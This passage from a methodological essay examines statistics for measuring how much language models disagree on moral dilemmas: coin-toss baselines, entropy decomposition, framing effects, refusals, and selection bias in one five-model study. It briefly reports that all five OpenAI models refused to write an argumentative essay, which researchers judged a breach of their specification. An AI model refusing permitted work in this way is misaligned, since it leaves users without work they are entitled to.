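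|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.75 | none in set | 0.48 | 2.57 |
| 4–1 | −0.50 | 1.22 | −1.30 | 0.92 |
| 3–2 | −1.75 | −0.82 | −3.07 | −0.72 |

The scores in the last column, unlike the others, test whether the panel agrees more than coin tosses would. A high score is evidence of agreement, but a score near or below zero shows only a lack of such evidence, because five models with firm but opposed views can produce a 3–2 split as easily as five models that guess.

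With so few models, exact probabilities are more reliable than z-scores. If each of five models chose its verdict by flipping a fair coin, they would split 3–2 in 62.5 percent of cases, 4–1 in 31.25 percent and 5–0 in 6.25 percent. The last figure is the sum of a 1/32 chance of five "permissible" verdicts and a 1/32 chance of five "impermissible" ones. On a normal curve, the 5–0 split's score of 2.57 would have a two-sided probability of about 1 percent.

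With a panel of five models, even a unanimous verdict misses the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, so no single case can distinguish the panel's verdicts from coin tosses by that standard. A unanimous panel of six would meet the threshold, since the probability of six matching tosses is 0.031. With nine models, an 8–1 split would be enough (0.039), but a 7–2 split would not.

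A whole set of cases provides much stronger evidence. In ten cases, coin tosses would produce an average of 0.6 unanimous verdicts, and the chance of getting six or more, as Set A did, is about one in 100,000. Set C looks almost exactly like coin tossing, which would produce an average of 6.25 splits of 3–2 and 3.1 splits of 4–1. A researcher who saw only Set C's z-scores could easily miss this resemblance, because they show no unusual cases.

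The coin can also be weighted. If it lands on "permissible" 88 percent of the time, to match Set B, unanimity on "permissible" is unsurprising, but unanimity on "impermissible" would happen in about one in 40,000 cases. A fair coin is suitable for testing whether the panel favours either answer, but a coin weighted to match the panel's overall answers is better for finding cases that the models treat differently from the rest.

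Both versions assume independent verdicts, so unanimity among models with shared habits is less surprising than these figures imply.

### The spread of scores across twelve models

Zhang and colleagues also used a standard deviation to find divisive requests, but they calculated it across the models' scores on each request, not across cases. This measure is absolute, because a request's standard deviation doesn't depend on the other requests in the collection.

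The panel had five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Asking a model directly for a score often gave unreliable results, so the researchers first had Claude 4 Opus describe a range of possible answers to each request, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). They then matched each of the twelve responses to a point in this range. For each of the two conflicting values, they calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores, and they kept the larger of the two results. A request counted as high disagreement if that result was at least 1.5.

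At that level, at least two models must differ by three points or more, which is enough to go from favouring a value to opposing it. The cut-off detects an even split more readily than a single outlier. If six models score 2 and six score 5, the standard deviation is 1.5 and the request qualifies. If eleven models give the same score and one differs by five points, the standard deviation is only 1.38 and the request does not qualify. When eleven models agree, the request qualifies only if they are at one end of the scale and the twelfth is at the other.

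Zhang and colleagues checked compliance with OpenAI's specification on 1,000 requests drawn at random from each of three groups, and recorded how often all five OpenAI models failed. A response failed if at least two of the three judge models classified it as non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Requests | All five OpenAI models fail | Compared with random requests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1% | 1× |
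| High disagreement among all twelve models | 3.6% | 3.3× |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 5.1% | 4.6× |

This test is based on the idea that when five models respond very differently, a clear and consistent specification would probably accept at least one of the responses. If it accepts none, the specification may be at fault. The result supports this idea, but the factor of 4.6 is imprecise because it compares about 51 requests with 11. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 2.4 to 8.8.

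Among the requests that divided the OpenAI models, all five models failed on 9.7 percent of those with high disagreement and 0.7 percent of those with low disagreement. When one judge's objection was enough to fail a response, the figure for high disagreement rose to 49.4 percent, so the failure rate depends heavily on how strict the check is.

Even at 5.1 percent, about nineteen in twenty flagged requests do not show this kind of failure. Searching for disagreement also misses failures that all the models share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so their disagreement score was low, but Zhang and colleagues considered the refusals a breach of the specification's rules on presenting different points of view.

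### Two camps or one outlier

A single disagreement score may not distinguish a divisive case from an unusual model. On the scale from 0 to 6, the six–six split described above has a standard deviation of 1.5. If eleven models score a request 0 and one scores it 6, the standard deviation is 1.66, so that request ranks higher even though only one model disagrees. Zhang and colleagues therefore examined outliers separately, defining an outlier as a response at least four points away from those of at least nine other models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most outliers.

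*EvalMORAAL* sorts conflicts by the pattern of scores. Twenty models rated how acceptable various kinds of behaviour are in particular countries, on a scale from −1 to 1. The 1,357 combinations of country and topic came from two international surveys. The models were describing local norms rather than giving their own moral verdicts, but the sorting method would work for either.

A combination counted as a conflict if two models' scores differed by at least 0.38, which gave 348 conflicts:

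| Pattern | Conflicts | Share | Typical topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 244 | 70% | homosexuality, abortion, divorce |
| Continuous spread of scores | 77 | 22% | political violence, tax evasion |
| Single outlier | 27 | 8% | none given |

The 70 percent suggests that most of these disagreements come from the topic rather than one model's peculiarities. A researcher would learn more about the 27 outlier conflicts by examining the model that dissented in each.

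The total of 348 conflicts is a poor measure of how much the models disagree, because the cut-off is relative. The researchers set it at the 75th percentile of the differences between models, so a quarter of those differences lie above it by design. The 348 conflicts are 26 percent of the 1,357 combinations. If all the models' scores had been twice as close together, the cut-off would have been 0.19 instead of 0.38, and the number of conflicts would have been the same. A percentile cut-off guarantees a manageable number of cases to review but, like a z-score, cannot show whether disagreement is common.

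### Flagged cases and human opinion

A case that divides models may not divide people. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compares disagreement among models with disagreement among people on images that many people have labelled, including photographs of objects and facial expressions. The two had only a weak to moderate correlation. Human annotators disagreed about many of the object photographs on which all the models agreed, and disagreed strongly about some of those photographs.

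In the same study, the models classified 84 percent of the object photographs and 49 percent of the faces with more than 95 percent average confidence. The models almost never disagreed about these images, but human disagreement was about six times as high as model disagreement for the objects and ten times as high for the faces. These ratios may not hold for moral cases, but they show that a filter based on models can miss many items that people find ambiguous.

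Some evidence from rules and policies is more encouraging. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* reports a substantial positive correlation between simulated raters' and real people's ambiguity scores for university speech policies. The simulated raters were language models told to answer as particular kinds of people, such as an administrator or a student activist. The study covers only one domain, with 20 policies written for the study, and it compares whole policies, not individual cases. A researcher who wants to flag moral cases that divide people would still need human raters to judge a sample of both flagged and unflagged cases.

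### Standardising each model's ratings

Z-scores have another use that is easy to confuse with flagging cases. When models rate cases on a scale, a researcher may standardise each model's ratings by subtracting that model's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This puts lenient and severe models on a common scale, but it can also remove a real moral disagreement between them.

Suppose that two models rate how wrong four actions are, from 1 (not wrong) to 7 (extremely wrong):

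| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1's rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Model 2's rating | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Standardised rating, both models | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

The models' raw ratings differ by three points on every case, but their standardised ratings are identical. If a raw rating above 4 means that an action is wrong, Model 2 rates three of the four actions as wrong and Model 1 rates none as wrong. The standardised ratings show that the models rank the actions in the same order, but not that Model 2 is much stricter.

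The argument for standardising is that a model may simply favour high numbers, as some people do on questionnaires. Asking for the same judgement in different forms can test this. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares models' positions on dilemmas using graded ratings, yes-or-no answers and other models' readings of their written responses. The order of the dilemmas was much the same on each measure, so it did not depend on the words "yes" and "no". If a model is still severe when it answers in words, a tendency to favour high numbers cannot explain its severity, and standardising would remove part of its moral view.

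Real models differ in severity, by amounts that vary with the topic. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' average ratings of short moral vignettes with human averages. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. OpenAI's models gave particularly low ratings to violations of loyalty. Standardising each model's ratings across all the vignettes would remove its overall severity but keep these differences between topics, whereas standardising within each topic would remove both.

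Besides collecting ratings, *EvalMORAAL* measures how much more likely each model is to complete a sentence with an approving phrase than a disapproving one. It rescales these likelihood scores separately for each model to run from −1 to 1, so a model that barely distinguishes between topics ends up with the same range as one that distinguishes sharply.

This does not affect the study's main comparison, the correlation between each model's scores and the survey answers, because stretching or shifting a model's scores leaves a correlation unchanged. The researchers looked for conflicts in the unstretched direct ratings. If they had used the stretched scores, two models could have appeared to conflict over a topic they had originally scored almost the same. Researchers who standardise by model can show differences in severity by reporting each model's original mean and standard deviation next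 to the standardised results.

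## Separating a model's inconsistency from disagreement between models

Sets A and B record one verdict per model on each case. But a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a 3–2 split may come from models that tend towards different verdicts or from models whose verdicts change between runs.

If two models each answer "permissible" on 90 percent of runs of a case, both will answer "permissible" on 81 percent of paired runs (0.9 × 0.9) and "impermissible" on 1 percent, so they will agree 82 percent of the time. Two runs of the same model also match 82 percent of the time. A researcher who ran each model once would see a mismatch 18 percent of the time and might mistake it for a difference between the models.

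In general, if one model answers "permissible" with probability p and the other with probability q, then on that case:

average self-agreement − agreement between the models = (p − q)²

Self-agreement is the chance that two runs of the same model give the same answer. If one model answers "permissible" in 90 percent of runs and another does so in 10 percent, their average self-agreement is 0.82, but agreement between them is only 0.18. The gap of 0.64 reflects their different leanings, and estimating it requires at least two runs of each model.

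Case 6 of Set A split 3–2. This split would occur every time if three models always gave one answer and the other two always gave the opposite answer. But five identical models that each answer "permissible" 60 percent of the time would also split 3–2 on 58 percent of attempts.

Models seem to disagree with each other more often than they contradict themselves. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, four models judged 2,939 Reddit posts three times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1 percent of posts, and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6 percent. The four models' rates imply that two runs of the same model disagreed on about 5.5 percent of posts on average. Two different models disagreed on 29.2 percent, so inconsistency within models explains no more than about a fifth of the disagreement between them. That share could be larger in other studies, because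 this one used a fairly low temperature, which makes a model's answers vary less between runs.

### Splitting entropy into two parts

Entropy can separate the two sources when there are several runs per model. For a set of verdicts with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it is:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

With two possible verdicts, entropy is 0 bits if every run gives the same verdict and 1 bit if the runs split evenly. A 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

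Pooling all the runs from all the models gives a total that divides exactly:

pooled entropy = average entropy within models + divergence between models

The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is never negative, because a mixture of several sets of verdicts has at least as much entropy as the sets have on average. *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same identity to one model, with different stretches of text in place of different models.

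Here are four invented panels of four models, each model with many runs on one case:

| Each model's rate of answering "permissible" | Pooled entropy | Average within models | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

In the top three panels, half of all verdicts are "permissible". In the 50 percent panel, every model gives that verdict half the time, so the models don't differ at all. In the panel of 100s and 0s, two models always give it and two never do. Running each model only once would often fail to distinguish these two panels, because the panel of 100s and 0s always splits 2–2 and the 50 percent panel does so three times in eight.

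With one run per model, each model's measured entropy is 0, so the formula counts all the pooled entropy as differences between models. A few runs per model reduce this error but don't eliminate it. For the panel of four evenly wavering models, the true divergence is 0, but the estimate averages about 0.25 bits with three runs each and 0.06 bits with ten. Comparing self-agreement with agreement between models avoids this bias if self-agreement is calculated from pairs of separate runs.

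### MoralChoice

Scherrer and colleagues introduced this way of analysing moral verdicts in MoralChoice, their 2023 survey of 28 models. They based the scenarios on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". They used GPT-4 to draft the cases in which one action was clearly preferable, and three annotators checked each one. They wrote 100 of the ambiguous cases by hand and used an older OpenAI model to generate more in the same style.

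Each model answered every ambiguous case ten times in each of the six question forms, making 60 answers, and every clear case five times in each form, making 30. Scherrer and colleagues then calculated two figures for each model and case. One is the average entropy within a question form, which shows how much the model wavers when the wording stays fixed. The other is consistency across forms, defined as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. The entropy of all the model's answers together is therefore:

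total entropy = average entropy within forms + (1 − consistency)

The divergence in this formula compares one model's answers across question forms, not those of different models. It can identify a model that always picks whichever option comes first. Half the forms reverse the order, so such a model chooses each action half the time and has a total entropy of 1 bit, the same as an undecided model. But its entropy within each form and its consistency are both 0, whereas both are 1 for an undecided model.

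Together, the two formulas split the entropy pooled over models, forms and runs into wavering within a form, divergence between forms and divergence between models. Four models that always pick the first option would have 1 bit of pooled entropy, all of it from divergence between forms.

In the clear cases, most of the 28 models favoured the action that annotators preferred. The least certain models were among the smallest. Three small OpenAI models gave consistent answers to each form of a question but different answers across forms, while small models from Google and BigScience gave varying answers even when the form stayed the same. In the ambiguous cases most models were uncertain, but seven, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, had an average entropy of about 0.7, which corresponds to choosing one action roughly 80 percent of the time. Some of these seven also favoured the same actions.

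All 28 models are now obsolete and the results are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the scenarios. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses them to test whether a model gives the same verdict when the order of the options is reversed. As the title suggests, a model can pass this test and still give a bad verdict.

### Rewriting the story or the prompt

Running the same prompt repeatedly does not reveal inconsistency that appears only when the prompt changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* studied this by using another model to rewrite the Reddit posts in its dataset while keeping the moral conflict the same. It then measured the flip rate, the share of verdicts that differed from the tested model's most common verdict on the original post.

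| Change to the post | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | adding a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasion cue | adding that friends took the narrator's side | 10.8% |
| Point of view | telling the story in the third person | 24.3% |

Surface edits probably had a small effect of their own, though the researchers regard the surface flips as largely noise. Their reason is that the three runs of an original post failed to match on 4 to 13 percent of posts, depending on the model. Those figures overstate the noise in a flip rate, which compares one new run with the most common of three verdicts. If a model wavers between two verdicts, one new run will differ from the most common verdict only a third to two thirds as often as three runs fail to match. The average noise in the flip rate is therefore about 3 to 5.5 percent.

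Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, but some of that effect may have come from other changes. The rewritten posts also left out references to the Reddit forum, and the models chose from differently worded verdicts.

Flips were most common on posts where a model's answers already varied between runs. The researchers ran 200 original posts 15 times through each model and measured this variation as entropy, scaled from 0 to 1. Predicted flip rates were 15 to 25 percent for posts with an entropy of about 0.05 and 35 to 55 percent for posts with an entropy of 0.4.

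They also changed the prompt but kept the story the same. One version asked for the explanation before the verdict, and another moved the instructions into the system message, a separate part of the input that usually holds standing instructions. Across these structured prompts, the same model gave the same verdict 67.6 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. Different models given the same prompt had agreed slightly more often, on 70.8 percent of posts.

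The 67.6 percent probably understates stability on ordinary posts. The researchers balanced this sample so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were split equally among four categories. In the full collection, more than half of all verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were the least likely to change. On the 100 unedited posts in the sample, switching between structured prompts changed 22.5 to 28 percent of verdicts.

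Repeated runs of the same prompt can miss some of a model's inconsistency. GPT-4.1 was the most self-consistent of the four models when the prompt stayed the same, but moving the instructions to the system message changed 39 percent of its verdicts on the unedited posts, compared with 11 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tests whether models judge similar cases consistently. The researchers told each model to reason within one school of ethics, gave it scenarios that differed only minimally, and found significant inconsistency in several recent models. Such inconsistency is harder to interpret than a changed answer to an identical story, because even a small difference between scenarios may be morally relevant.

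### What a yes-or-no question adds

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* tests the answer format in more detail, with over 1.35 million calls to ten models. Some models ran with several reasoning settings, giving 23 configurations in total. Each of the 20 dilemmas presents a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping it.

In the graded version, models rated how acceptable each of a dilemma's two courses of action was. The difference between the two ratings gives the model's position, from −1 to 1. The study asked for these ratings in 24 equivalent forms, varying the wording, the length of the scale and which end meant "acceptable". After allowing for variation between runs, the typical spread of positions across forms was between 0.10 and 0.21 within each configuration. This spread measures how far one model's position moves when only the form changes,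 not how far models differ from each other.

In the binary version, models answered "Do you approve?" on some runs and "Do you oppose?" on others. The study measured how often a model chose the rule-breaking course when "yes" stood for it, then subtracted how often it did so when "no" stood for it. The difference is 0 for a model that chooses that course equally often under both wordings and −1 for a model that always answers "no". With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91, so it answered "no" to nearly everything.

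This is the worst binary result, and other configurations had differences close to zero. Still, it is more than four times the largest graded spread. The two figures are roughly comparable because both measure distance from a model's average position on a scale from −1 to 1.

Reversing the printed order of "yes" and "no" separated Claude Sonnet 4.5's total bias of −0.91 into a bias of −0.70 towards the word "no" and one of −0.21 towards whichever option came last. With reasoning on, the total moved 0.70 closer to zero.

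A format can bias answers even when the difference is near zero. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, had a difference of only −0.08. But when the letters A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it showed a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever letter stood for it. The study measured that pull by swapping "approve" for "oppose" to reverse the question. When it rewrote the whole question instead, the pull shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer clearly different from zero.

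Repeating a prompt would have uncovered little of this, because in the graded version, variation between runs accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation across forms in the median configuration. With ten answers per case, researchers will therefore usually learn more from running five forms twice each than from running one form ten times.

Models can answer in their own words instead of in a fixed format. Such answers gave much the same ranking of the dilemmas as the graded ratings did, and two judge models both found a clear decision in 97.5 percent of 23,035 of them.

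### Asking whether someone should or should not

Elkins and Chun (2026) tested the effect of negation on 16 models and 14 dilemmas in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, with 30 answers to each prompt. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" or, in a separate prompt, "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with the negative statement as endorsement of the robbery.

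They summarise each model with a Negation Sensitivity Index, the gap between its highest and lowest endorsement rates across the different framings. It is 0 for a model that is unaffected by framing and 1 for complete reversal. The main index also includes two more complicated framings, which change more than the negation. These are the results for the simple pair:

| Group | Endorsement under "should" | Endorsement under "should not" | Sum of agreement rates minus 1 |
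|---|---|---|---|
| 8 US commercial models | 25% | 34% | −0.08 |
| 4 Chinese models | 37% | 21% | +0.16 |
| 4 small open models | 24% | 77% | −0.54 |

The last column is the sum of the rates of agreement with the two statements, minus 1. It is 0 for a model that agrees with exactly one of them, negative for a model that tends to disagree and positive for one that tends to agree. The small open models disagreed with both statements about three quarters of the time.

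The jump from 24 to 77 percent therefore does not mean these models came to favour robbery and similar acts. Two people coded 198 responses from across the study, and of the 102 that the binary method counted as endorsements, 39 (38 percent) did not support the action. In 25 of those, the model's reasoning opposed it. Across all the models, support by human coding was 34 percent under "should" and 26 percent under "should not", so the instability is real but smaller than the binary figures suggest.

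With the temperature set to zero, a model can give the same verdict every time it sees the same wording and still reverse it when the wording changes. Elkins and Chun found that this setting increased sensitivity to framing in seven of the models, although they used an older method of calculation and trust only the direction of the change.

Agreement between pairs of models fell from 73 percent under "should" to 59 percent under "should not". Part of the fall occurred because endorsement was closer to an even split under the negative wording, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. Based on the group averages, chance agreement falls from about 0.60 to 0.51, and a chance-corrected coefficient like Fleiss' kappa would fall from roughly 0.33 to 0.16.

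### Habits that models share

An answering habit can raise or lower agreement between models, depending on whether they share it. Suppose two models are unsure about the same 40 percent of cases and give a default answer to each of them. On the other 60 percent, each model gives its own judgement, and half of those judgements are "permissible". The table shows how often the two models would agree.

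| What the models do when unsure | Their own judgements are unrelated | Their own judgements are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Give their own judgement anyway | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both answer "impermissible" | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| One answers "permissible", the other "impermissible" | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A shared default makes unrelated models look fairly similar, and opposite defaults make models with identical judgements look quite different. Correcting for chance does not remove the false similarity. When two models have unrelated judgements but share a default, each answers "permissible" 30 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.58, and kappa is 0.29 instead of 0. Kappa corrects for a tendency that applies equally to every case, but the default applies only to cases where both models are unsure.

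Such habits seem to be strongest on hard cases. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that the effect of the answer format was largest on dilemmas where a model's graded position was close to neutral and tended to vanish where that position was firm. In the yes-or-no questions, Google's models leaned towards the option printed first, while the Claude models with a sizeable position effect leaned towards the one printed last. Printing the options in one fixed order would therefore tend to raise agreement among those Claude models on close cases and lower their agreement with Google's.

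The remedy is to ask each question in both orders and both polarities, then average each model's answers before comparing models. The answers of a model that always says "no" will then average to an even split, which the entropy formula will count as an effect of the question form. Reversing only the order does not remove a preference for a particular word.

### Refusals and ties

Researchers also have to decide what to do when a model gives no verdict. Suppose three models answer "permissible" and two refuse. Dropping the refusals gives pairwise agreement of 1, because every remaining pair matches. Counting refusal as a third verdict gives 0.4, because four of the ten pairs match, including one that agrees only in refusing. Alpha can be calculated with the missing verdicts left as empty cells, but researchers still have to decide which treatment suits their study.

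Scherrer and colleagues told models not to say that they could not answer moral questions, and dropped any invalid answers. If a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, they assigned that form a probability of 0.5. A model that always refused would therefore look the same as one that split evenly between the two actions. A model that always chose the same action in five forms and always refused in the sixth would get an entropy of 0.41 bits, entirely because of the substituted 0.5.

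Differences in how often models refuse to answer can be mistaken for moral differences. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats a study that had appeared to show that reasoning makes models more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm one person to save several. In the trolley problem, where someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, all four models gave almost uniformly utilitarian answers to some versions of the prompt. In other versions, they differed in how often they refused or were undecided instead. Verdicts still differed in the footbridge problem, where saving the five means pushing someone to his death. When the prompt described the scenario, reasoning models gave utilitarian answers 43 to 71 percent of the time, and the others never did. The paper recommends testing several prompts, with about 100 answers to each.

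Refusals also depend on settings unrelated to the case. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of 480 requests to rate two veterinary dilemmas when its reasoning was off, but none when it had a fixed reasoning budget. The paper's main comparison excludes both dilemmas, so it uses the same cases for every model.

When models answer freely, someone has to decide which answers count as verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports "no verdict" on 21 percent of unedited posts when the prompt contained only the dilemma and didn't ask for a judgement. The true rate may be lower, because a model classified the responses, and in a check against two human raters it chose "no verdict" for 40 percent of items, while they chose it for 15 to 19 percent. By contrast, the judge model that Elkins and Chun tested never classified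 a response as uncertain or a refusal, although people had put 23 of the 198 responses in those categories. Both classifiers' counts of refusals would need human checks before they could be used safely.

A study should list the models' refusals and calculate agreement twice, once leaving refusals out and once counting refusal as a separate answer. If the two results differ much, the study should report both.

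Reducing repeated runs to a majority verdict can produce ties. With ten runs, a model equally likely to give either of two verdicts will tie on about a quarter of cases. An odd number of runs prevents ties between two verdicts but not among three or more. The Reddit researchers excluded 40 posts because of three-way ties, a small loss among 2,939, but dropping ties removes the cases where a model is least consistent. Breaking every tie in favour of "permissible" would bias all the models toward the same verdict.

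Majority verdicts also exaggerate small differences. If one model answers "permissible" 55 percent of the time and another 45 percent, their majority verdicts would be opposite with enough runs, even though single answers from the two models match almost as often as two answers from the same model. Using each model's proportions instead of its majority verdict avoids both problems.

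## How the choice of cases determines the result

The agreement Madur reports among five models depends heavily on which of the 100 cases are included. With reasoning off and the majority of three runs as each model's verdict, alpha was 0.78 for the full set. It was 0.08, which the paper describes as near chance, on the 21 cases where at least one model dissented, and 1 on the other 79.

Madur acknowledges that the value of 1 follows from how the paper sorted the cases and is not a finding. The paper's hypothesis that agreement collapses on hard cases is judged "tautological in part". The value of 0.08 also results largely from the sorting.

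### Why alpha is low on any disputed set

When a panel of five models disagrees on a case, six of the ten pairs of verdicts agree if the split is 4–1, and four agree if it is 3–2. If the verdicts divide about evenly across all cases, expected disagreement is 0.5. Alpha is then 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2 if every case splits 4–1, and 1 − 0.6/0.5 = −0.2 if every case splits 3–2. A more lopsided overall division lowers the upper limit of 0.2. A set containing only disputed cases would therefore give an alpha fairly close to zero even if only one model dissented in each case.

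An alpha of zero is also the wrong benchmark for chance here. If five fair coins produced the verdicts and a researcher kept only the cases with a dissent, two thirds of those cases would split 3–2, the average would be 4.7 agreeing pairs and alpha would be about −0.07. The models agreed more than that, averaging 5.4 pairs, even though these cases were picked because the models disagreed. About 15 of the 21 cases split 4–1, and coins would produce at least that many 4–1 splits about once in 2,500 attempts.

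Madur lists the individual votes for 13 of the 21 cases. Nine of these split 4–1. The lone dissenter was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three cases, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 in two each, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 in one each, so no single model accounts for the disagreement. In the footbridge problem, which the paper calls the canonical hard case, only Gemini approved of pushing a stranger to his death to save five people.

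### The mix of easy and disputed cases

Unanimous cases contribute no disagreement, so alpha for a whole set depends on how many cases are disputed and how badly:

alpha = 1 − (share of cases disputed × average disagreement on those cases) / expected disagreement

In this study the share of disputed cases was 0.21, average disagreement on them was 0.457, and the published alpha implies expected disagreement of about 0.438. The formula gives an alpha of 1 − 0.22 = 0.78. The next table varies the share and holds the other two quantities fixed.

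| Share of cases disputed | Pairwise agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 21% (as published) | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 75% | 0.66 | 0.22 |

Each extra percentage point of disputed cases lowers alpha by about 0.01. An alpha of 0.78 is thus close to a restatement of the fact that 21 percent of the cases were disputed, and that percentage depends on what the researcher put into the set. Madur wrote all 100 scenarios, drawing on moral philosophy, moral psychology and current policy debates. The categories differed a lot in how often they divided the models:

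| Category | Cases | Disputed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley problems | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| Moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity) | 25 | 8 | 32% |
| The same dilemma with different people in it | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| The same dilemma in two wordings | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Contemporary policy dilemmas | 10 | 1 | 10% |

A study that used only the 40 cases in the top two rows would have found pairwise agreement of 0.85 and an alpha of roughly 0.66. With only the other 60 cases, it would have found pairwise agreement of 0.94 and an alpha of roughly 0.86. Both alphas again use the full set's expected disagreement. The models, prompt and statistic are the same in both calculations, so the difference of roughly 0.20 in alpha comes from the choice of cases. It is far larger than the 0.01 difference between the two reasoning modes.

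### Regression to the mean

With reasoning on, agreement on the 21 disputed cases rose from 5.4 to 6.7 pairs, and alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23. Some rise was likely even if reasoning had no effect, because these cases were chosen for their disagreement. A result that is extreme partly by chance will usually be less extreme when measured again, an effect called regression to the mean.

A hypothetical panel of five models shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose every case has an obvious verdict, and each model gives it 95 percent of the time and errs at random otherwise. In a first round, the models would be unanimous on about 77 of 100 cases. On the other 23, an average of 5.8 of the 10 pairs of models would agree. If the same models judged the same cases again, the average would rise to about 9.0 pairs for those 23 cases and fall from 10 to about 9.0 for the other 77.

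The rise in the real study was much smaller, so most of the disagreements between these models were stable. Luck still accounted for some of the rise. Madur reports that with reasoning on, one model dissented in each of four previously unanimous cases, a different model each time. The published averages imply that the 21 disputed cases gained 26 agreeing pairs and these four lost 16, so reasoning added about ten agreeing pairs out of roughly 1,000 across the whole set.

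If the paper had instead selected the cases that were disputed with reasoning on, turning reasoning *off* would have appeared to raise agreement, by between 0.6 and 1.0 pairs per case. The published rise from turning reasoning on is 1.2 before rounding. The published counts imply that between 18 and 21 cases were disputed with reasoning on, so the number of disputed cases hardly changed. A rise at least about half the size of the published one can therefore appear whichever mode is used to select the cases.

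Madur supports the rise with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test (p = 0.026). The test assumes that, if reasoning has no effect, rises and falls of a given size are equally likely. This assumption fails on disputed cases, because a 4–1 split can gain four agreeing pairs but lose only two, and a 3–2 split can only gain. The paper cautions that the p-value would not be significant after correcting for the study's roughly 20 comparisons, and that the 95 percent interval for the change in alpha, from −0.05 to 0.36, includes zero. Neither caution addresses selection. More cases would narrow the interval, but around an estimate that is too high.

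The same pattern turns up in tests of factual knowledge. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to successive versions of two small open models, ten times each. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points. Among questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at most 20 percent of the time, 163 improved by more than measurement error would explain and none got worse. Among those it had answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. (The analysis left out questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, which makes such movements look more common.)

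Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many changes of this kind would appear if the version made no difference. Llama had more improvements and more declines than shuffling usually produced. The other model, Qwen, got worse on 254 questions, but shuffling often produced more declines than that, with a 95th percentile of 299.

A study of reasoning modes could use a similar control. The researcher would randomly choose, for each case, which mode's verdicts count as the first round, then select the disputed cases from that round and measure how much agreement changes in the other. Repeating this thousands of times would show how large a rise selection alone produces. The researcher has to select the disputed cases again in each repetition, because shuffling only the 21 chosen cases would leave the bias in place.

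Another control is to pick the disputed cases from one run with reasoning off, measure agreement on them in a second run with reasoning off, and compare the result with agreement when reasoning is on. Madur collected three runs per model and released the responses, so anyone can try this without new data. In each configuration, a model's verdict varied between runs on at most seven of the 100 cases. When the only dissenting model on a case switches to the majority verdict, four more pairs of models agree, so six or seven such switches would be enough to produce the whole gain of 26.

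### Choosing contested cases in advance

The safest way to avoid these problems is to decide which cases are contested before looking at the verdicts under study. Experts or annotators can sort the cases, as they did for MoralChoice's low- and high-ambiguity cases. This requires few resources and allows for unexpected results, such as models agreeing on a "hard" case or disagreeing on an "easy" one.

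In the discussion section, Madur names ticking-bomb torture, gene editing of embryos, autonomous weapons and predictive policing among the scenarios on which the models disagreed, and notes that people divide over such cases too. But the paper's list of the 21 disputed scenarios includes no ticking-bomb case and only one contemporary dilemma, about AI safety and the race for more capable systems. If the list is right, all five models agreed on gene editing, autonomous weapons and predictive policing, and a study that had labelled these as contested in advance would have reported high agreement on them.

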